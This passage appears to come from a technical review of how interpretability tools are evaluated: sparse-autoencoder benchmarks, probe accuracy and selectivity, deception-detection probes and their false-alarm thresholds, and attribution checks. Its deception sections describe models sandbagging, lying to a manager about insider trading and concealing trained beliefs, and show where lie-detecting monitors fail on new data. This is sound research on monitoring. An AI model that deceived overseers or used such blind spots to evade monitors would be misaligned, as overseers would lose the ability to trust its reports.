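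Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two public datasets. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on many sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the official label on 25%. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent that fired on punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts.

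They later found both problems with logistic regression as well, so a dictionary was not strictly necessary. But by then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have found the problems without a dictionary. A dictionary is also more practical here because it can break the difference between two sets of texts down into several latents, many of which already have labels, whereas an ordinary probe gives only one direction.

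Smith and colleagues mention other promising uses, including auditing models, generating hypotheses about collections of text, and removing concepts from models that generate images. They also cite a case in which dictionaries beat simpler methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text), though they consider the task fairly niche and the concept simple.

The evidence that dictionaries help with discovery is mostly a handful of such cases, without the controlled comparisons that exist for probing. SAEBench does not fill this gap, because all of its functional tests start from concepts people have already labelled. Someone who wants a dictionary for exploration can therefore learn little from its score on these tests.

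### Scoring the same dictionary five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which he had helped build. One of the six, sae-probes, was added later and replaces the five datasets of the original sparse probing test with the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues.

Chanin first scored one public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The dictionary stayed the same, so any variation was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two dictionaries that one run of each can reliably show, at the usual 95% level, is

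$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$, about 2.78, accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
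| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

Suppose two dictionaries score 0.72 and 0.69 on one-latent sparse probing, the same gap as between Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary and their best partly random one. With one run of each, that difference could easily be noise, because the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. We calculate from Chanin's formula that averaging three runs of each dictionary would lower that threshold to about 0.02.

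TPP was much worse. With 10 latents removed, the dictionary scored 0.025, but by the same formula a difference would have to be about 0.04 to be reliable.

The combined RAVEL score was much more stable across runs than its two parts. Cause and isolation each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, against 0.001 for their average. The average could be this stable only if runs that changed the intended fact more often also disturbed other facts more often. A user who cares mainly about cause or isolation therefore can't rely on the stability of the combined score.

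The explanation score in the table is fairly steady because it is an average over 1,000 latents. This is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that scores for individual latents vary greatly with the test passages.

These thresholds apply most directly to this dictionary. The noise varied by up to about a factor of two across the four dictionaries Chanin tested, and sometimes by more for SCR and TPP.

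### Scores that fall as training proceeds

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also followed four dictionaries through training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. He expected a good metric to rise during training, and sparse probing, sae-probes, explanation scores and the combined RAVEL score all rose.

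TPP scores fell during training for all four dictionaries when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even at the standard setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone using SCR to decide when to stop training could conclude that these dictionaries were best near the start.

If a dictionary's score falls with longer training, the test may be wrong, or the dictionary may really have become worse at separating concepts, for instance because absorption increased. To rule out the second explanation, Chanin needed dictionaries whose quality he could measure independently.

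He trained 35 dictionaries on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, whose true features are known. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and checked whether dictionaries that scored higher on them also had a higher MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a test ranked the dictionaries in the same order as MCC.

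For single features that the dictionaries were large enough to learn, sparse probing scores had a correlation with MCC of 0.70 when the probe used one latent and 0.49 when it used 16. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. Its correlation was higher (0.42) when the tests used features too rare for the dictionaries to have learned, which is the opposite of what should happen.

SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with dictionary quality when Chanin removed 10 latents. When he removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even at the standard setting, a perfect dictionary he built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

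A plausible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary may need only one latent for gender, so removing ten also removes nine others, which may carry information the classifier needs. This would also explain why the problem grows with the number removed. It does not explain why SCR fell during training for the BatchTopK dictionaries even when Chanin removed only two latents.

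Sparse probing had a different weakness. With 16 latents, a cut-off of 0.99 accuracy in detecting single features would have passed almost every trained dictionary, including some whose latents were far from the true directions. The dictionaries' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The artificial tests are limited by the data they use. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of that data, but these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained dictionaries. Explanation scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

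### Scrambling the latents' directions

Chanin also damaged a real dictionary on purpose. In one version, he shuffled the directions among the latents, so that each latent fired at the right time but wrote the wrong direction. In another, he replaced the dictionary with random weights and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 about the same. He used smaller versions of some tests here, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

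| Test | Original | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling didn't change the probing or explanation scores, which depend only on when latents fire. These scores therefore can't support a claim that strengthening or deleting a latent will have the effect its label suggests. The random version also scored surprisingly well on probing and would pass a cut-off of 0.7.

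SCR, by contrast, dropped to zero for both damaged versions. It can apparently detect a badly broken dictionary even though it ranks good ones unreliably. TPP dropped too, but its original score varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.029) that the drop is weak evidence.

The drop on RAVEL is large, but the control may have been easy to pass. In this test, Karvonen and colleagues put the dictionary's whole reconstruction into the model without adding back the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A dictionary with shuffled directions reconstructs badly, so the model probably fails at the task whichever latents the researcher edits.

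In a related check, Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries for a trained Pythia-1B with dictionaries for the same model before training. The trained model's dictionaries did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but the untrained model's dictionaries scored higher on TPP. The researchers caution that TPP was not designed to compare different models, since probes on an untrained model start from lower accuracy.

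### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers often need to choose between versions of the same design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. He trained each version from three random seeds and evaluated it at several points during training. For each metric, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of version and how much came from the seed or the point in training.

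The share from the version was above 20% for only seven of 34 metrics. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand times. The share was highest, at 78%, for the fraction of live latents. It was about 40% each for cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, variance explained, and mean squared error, and 25% to 27% for sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the combined RAVEL score.

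Chanin groups the top four as core reconstruction metrics, but the share of live latents does not measure reconstruction, and the other three measure nearly the same thing. Every version of SCR and TPP fell short of the 20% threshold, as did the increase in loss from splicing in the dictionary.

Some of this may be correct behaviour, since a good test of separation should find no difference between the four versions if they separate concepts equally well. Chanin had no independent measure of quality on the real model to check whether they do. But the metrics also ranked the versions differently. The average correlation between their rankings was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied dictionaries he had followed through training.

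This matters for claims that two dictionaries are equally good. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used SAEBench to compare two ways of getting a dictionary for a compressed model. They concluded that setting some of an existing dictionary's weights to zero works about as well as training a new one, which could save a lot of computation. But similar scores on a metric support that conclusion only if the metric would have revealed a difference if there were one. Their reconstruction scores are better evidence for it than SCR or TPP scores would be.

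### When a functional test is still the better guide

The usual argument for functional tests, that they are closer to what users want, still holds when the test is the user's own task. A team that wants to flag harmful prompts can compare a dictionary-based classifier with an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts and keep whichever works better. Chanin's findings do not undermine that choice, because the team doesn't need to know whether the latents match the model's features. The comparison requires a strong baseline and enough test data to distinguish a real difference from noise.

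The argument is much weaker for a general benchmark score, which researchers use to predict how a dictionary will do at other tasks. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests he audited, which he attributes to its many datasets and more carefully trained classifiers. But it measures only whether latents fire at the right time, so it is a poor basis for accepting a dictionary for steering or editing.

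This also weakens the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, but doesn't overturn it. SCR and TPP were only two of the five metrics they led on, along with sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, and the SCR margin is far larger than the noise Chanin measured for that metric. Their main SCR results came from removing 20 latents, and in Chanin's artificial test SCR still correlated positively with true quality when 20 were removed. The evidence is good enough to prefer Matryoshka dictionaries to older designs for separating concepts in a model like Gemma-2-2B, but too weak to choose between two similar Matryoshka dictionaries.

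Going back to reconstruction would not solve the problem. Its low noise makes small differences easy to detect, but the experiments with planted features showed that a dictionary can reconstruct better while its latents match the true features less well. In Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, the version with one nested size scored better on the reconstruction metrics in all three seeds, while the version with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents every time. The real model's features are unknown, so nobody can say which version was better.

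## Accepting a probe

When labelled examples exist, an ordinary probe usually detects a concept at least as well as a dictionary, so many teams will have to judge a probe. The labels make the probe easy to score, but teams usually want to make claims about the model or about unlabelled texts.

### Accuracy and the ROC curve

Held-out accuracy is the share of examples kept out of training that the probe classifies correctly. It means little without the score for always guessing the most common label. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on BERT to predict properties of words. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5% of the time, and their probe for broad parts of speech 92.3%. Both would pass a 90% cut-off, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1% on the first task and 31.8% on the second.

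Accuracy also depends on a decision threshold. A probe gives each example a score, and the researcher chooses how high the score must be to count as a "yes". Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate (the share of negative examples the probe flags) and recall (the share of positive examples it flags). The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

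The area under the ROC curve is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a probe needs a threshold to classify replies. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. On one dataset, one of the organisers' baseline probes had an area of 0.95 for a Qwen model, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was only 0.64. Another had an area of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. Both probes ranked the replies fairly well, but their thresholds were in the wrong place.

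A probe can also have a high area under the ROC curve but poor recall when false positives must be rare. The table gives the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, assuming the scores of positive and negative examples follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Area under the ROC curve | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so a team that needs few false alarms should measure recall directly.

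### Did the probe read the answer or learn it?

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from very little help in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

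$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% and the large network's was 97.3%, too close for an accuracy cut-off to separate them. The large network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that network learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Shrinking it to ten hidden units improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

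Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify individual words from it.

A universal cut-off for selectivity would not work either, because the score depends on how researchers design the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's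 other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly someone could transmit the labels to a person who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to fit the labels scores worse than an equally accurate probe that doesn't.

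Controls are most informative when they target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat the probes trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in ROC area for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

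### Removing the property

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. To test that, researchers can delete the property from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this for word prediction in BERT:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation. For a direction $w$ of length one, this replaces $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
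3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations on and measure how often the model still predicts the right word.

Removing any directions from BERT's representations can lower its accuracy, so Amnesic Probing also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this version of the experiment the input included the word it had to predict.

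| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

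Probes could detect phrase boundaries far better than guessing, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to settle how the two relate in general, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to refute the rule that a model uses any property a probe can detect accurately.

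The answer also depends on whether the word that BERT has to predict is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, removing information about phrase boundaries did slightly more harm than removing random directions.

The first row is much less convincing than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test with the original method and two newer ones. One of the newer methods, mean projection, removes one direction per label, found by comparing the average activation for that label with the average for all the others.

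| Property | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those two. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed this control every time. Their effects were also much smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 percentage points with the original method but only 7 to 15 with the newer ones, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

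As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This should restore performance if the removal deleted only the property. The retraining brought word prediction to about 97% after mean projection, and to 87% after the original method had removed grammatical relations.

These checks matter because a probe's direction can include features other than its concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a setting that made it as easy as possible to learn only the concept, and the trained probe still gave weight to other features. Deleting that probe's direction would damage those features too.

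*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores interventions on completeness, which is how thoroughly they change the target property, and on how well they leave other properties alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero, even though it leaves everything else intact. Canby and colleagues tested interventions on BERT, using sentences in which the verb had to agree with a singular or plural subject. No method was reliable in every layer, and deleting a property was far less reliable than changing it to another value, such as from singular to plural.

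Canby and colleagues measured completeness and side effects with additional probes, trained on separate data, so some of the uncertainty about what probes detect also applies to their scores. The researchers also tracked only one property besides the target, so an intervention could have had side effects they did not measure.

A removal test gives good evidence that the model uses a property if the effect is clearly larger than that of random removal and disappears when the labels are restored. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may recover the property in some other way.

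### The 1% custom

A team that wants an alarm for deception or misuse needs a probe that catches bad replies without flagging too many harmless ones. The team may not care whether the model relies on the probe's direction. For deception probes, researchers often set the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies trigger the alarm, then report recall.

The origin of the 1% is unclear, and nobody seems to have derived it from the consequences of a false alarm. A similar custom exists in research on attacks that infer whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting recall at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, because earlier results often corresponded to false-positive rates of 3% to 40%. But its examples were 0.1% and 0.001%, ten and a thousand times stricter than the probes' 1%.

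The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained a linear probe on statements of fact, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They score a reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. Their tests included roleplayed deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and a scenario in which a model acting as a trading bot can use an illegal tip and then lie about it to its manager.

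The headline result was a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and set the threshold so that 1% of those tokens scored above it, although the alarm applies to whole replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless replies scored above it instead, recall on the roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

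### How many alarms are real?

Deception may be much rarer than 1% of replies, in which case most alarms from a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would be false. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe has 95% recall. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real.

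In general, if $\pi$ is the share of replies that are deceptive, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million replies | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The table keeps recall at 95% as the threshold rises, which is a generous assumption. For about half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of deception. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of data. Even if a probe raises no false alarms in testing, a team needs about 30,000 harmless replies to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, compared with about 300 for 1%.

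A probe with many false alarms can still be a good first filter. In the example, someone who checks every alarm reads about 1% of the replies and finds 95% of the deceptive ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain 8% went to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the uncertainty in that comparison was large, and it cost far less than sending everything to the language model.

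Kramár and colleagues did not use a flat 1%. They chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several validation datasets:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The team weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks at 2. These weights are judgements too, but readers can see from them which mistakes the team considers worse, and anyone who disagrees can change them and recompute the threshold.

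### When the data change

A false-positive rate applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on much longer ones, including harmless coding requests that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
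|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Uses the highest-scoring single tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long document dilutes a short harmful request. Taking the highest single scores avoids this, but in a long document there are many more chances for a high score to occur by accident. Both probes had a false-positive rate of about 1% on short prompts, but on long ones the averaging probe missed harmful requests and the other flagged harmless text. Using a ten-token window largely solved the problem without any training on long prompts, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. But the ten-token probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

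Deception probes have done worse on new data. Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill design and three other detectors on models instructed to lie, then on models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They retrained the probes for each model and kept the 1% false-positive threshold, which they set on harmless replies to ordinary instructions. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. If its false-positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of about 5%. Its ROC area fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated deceptive replies from honest ones, but the threshold no longer suited those scores.

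Among the other detectors that did not read the model's reasoning, a new probe did best, scoring 0.65 on trained lies. It reads the model's activation at its answer to the question "did you lie?" A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe seems to have failed more because of the kind of lie than because of the training, since it did equally badly when Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender. The new probe did well on the instructed model and worse on the trained one, which suggests that training did weaken that probe's signal.

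Other tests gave similar results. EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each probe scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole models to recognise lies, which is a more powerful method than a linear probe. The area under the ROC curve reached 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Detectors generalised best between superficially similar settings, such as two in which a model claimed to be unable to do something.

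Sometimes researchers can identify the shortcut. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on numerical representations of text to detect sandbagging. Recall was 89% when the deceptive and honest texts could come from different models, but 2% when they came from the same one. The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. A held-out set with the same mixture of models would not have revealed this.

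A probe that fails on new data may still capture useful information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on roleplayed deception and tested them on the insider-trading and sandbagging data. When restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the new data. But choosing those directions required labels from the new data, which a team facing an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have.

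### Can the labels be trusted?

All these scores assume the labels are right, which is a strong assumption for deception. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and a model's beliefs are hard to establish. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest replies, infers them from other contexts. As *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains, in one setting a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

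Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such contradictions can have explanations other than deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a secret agent may be writing fiction. When they followed such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini almost always dropped the character. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

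They focus on strategic deception, in which a model says something because of the belief it will create. They conclude that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples to test a detector for it. A probe that works on reflexes or roleplay might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can currently check.

Some labels are wrong for more ordinary reasons. One part of *Liars' Bench* asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers. It disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but the researchers found a similarly high error rate when they inspected examples from the underlying question set by hand. If all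 the disputed lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the replies labelled as lies. A team that required 95% recall would reject that detector and might accept a probe that had learned to reproduce the labelling errors.

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies using rules, such as checking whether the answer changed under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review them with access to the correct answers. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for one kind of flattery.

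*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains its probes on labels assigned by a language model and excludes unlabelled passages from both training and evaluation. If the labelling model skips mainly ambiguous passages, the reported scores will overstate how well the probes work on real traffic, which includes such passages.

Better labels are possible, at least for factual questions. Cooney and colleagues also checked a version of the multiple-choice test that Wang and colleagues built separately. The checker flagged only one label as plainly wrong, which Cooney and colleagues disputed, and found 15 other questions ambiguous.

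## Accepting an attribution or a circuit

A probe reads one property from a model's activations, but it doesn't explain how the model produced a particular output. For that, researchers use attribution methods and circuits. They have no labels to score these explanations against, so they check whether the attribution scores sum to the expected total, or they change part of the input or the model and measure what happens.

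### Attributions that add up

For a model with output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, integrated gradients gives input variable $i$ the attribution

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the output's sensitivity to variable $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attributions for all the variables sum to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls completeness.

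The gradient at the input alone can be misleading. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 1.

In practice, a computer sums over evenly spaced points. In this example, 20 points give an attribution of 0.90 and 50 points give 0.96. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation model in the same paper needed 100 to 1,000 points. The paper advises developers to compare the total with the change in output and to add points if the two don't roughly match. The 5% is therefore a tolerance for numerical error, and the method's inventors did not derive it from how accurate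 an explanation needs to be.

An attribution can pass this check exactly and depend heavily on arbitrary choices. The table shows three attributions for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, where the function equals 1. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the variables from their baseline values to their actual values in every order and averages each variable's effect.

| Method | Baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
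|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the first baseline, $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole line, so it gets all the attribution. With the second, $x_2$ is smaller for the first half, and $x_1$ gets a negative attribution. Both baselines have an output of zero, as the method's inventors recommend, and all three totals are exactly right. A method that assigned the whole change to one randomly chosen variable would also pass a check on the total.

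The inventors also recommend a baseline that contains no signal, but more than one baseline meets that description. For images, they suggest a black picture and note that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the real image has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is zero even if the network recognised the object by its black parts. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word.

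Researchers can average over many baselines instead. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) adapts completeness to this case, so that the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. The result then depends on which baselines the researcher chose. The straight-line path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along any other path also satisfy completeness.

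The original integrated gradients paper defended its straight-line path with a proof that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and it gives other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. A user who accepts those axioms still has to choose a baseline.

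### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test checks whether the pixels highlighted by an attribution matter to the model. The researcher ranks the pixels by attribution, scrambles the top ones, and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls. A large fall suggests that the attribution picked out important pixels.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that scrambled images look unnatural, so the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like them in training. The paper turns to axioms because none of the other empirical tests it considered could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of altering the data.

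ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses the objection about unfamiliar images. The researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held information about the label.

However, retraining changes the model under test. Suppose the left and right sides of an image contain the same clue, and the original model uses only the left one. A correct attribution would highlight the left side. Deleting that side and retraining would barely lower accuracy, because the new model would learn to use the right side. The correct attribution would therefore fail the test. This makes ROAR better at finding which pixels are informative about the label than which ones a given model used.

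### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test that keeps the image unchanged and replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. A saliency map shows how much each pixel mattered. If it explains what the model learned, it should change when the weights are replaced. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for instance, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the explanation changes with the weights.

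"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained model's weights either layer by layer until the whole network was random, or in one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. It also compared saliency maps for a model trained on the real labels with maps for one trained on shuffled labels. It measured how much the maps changed using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

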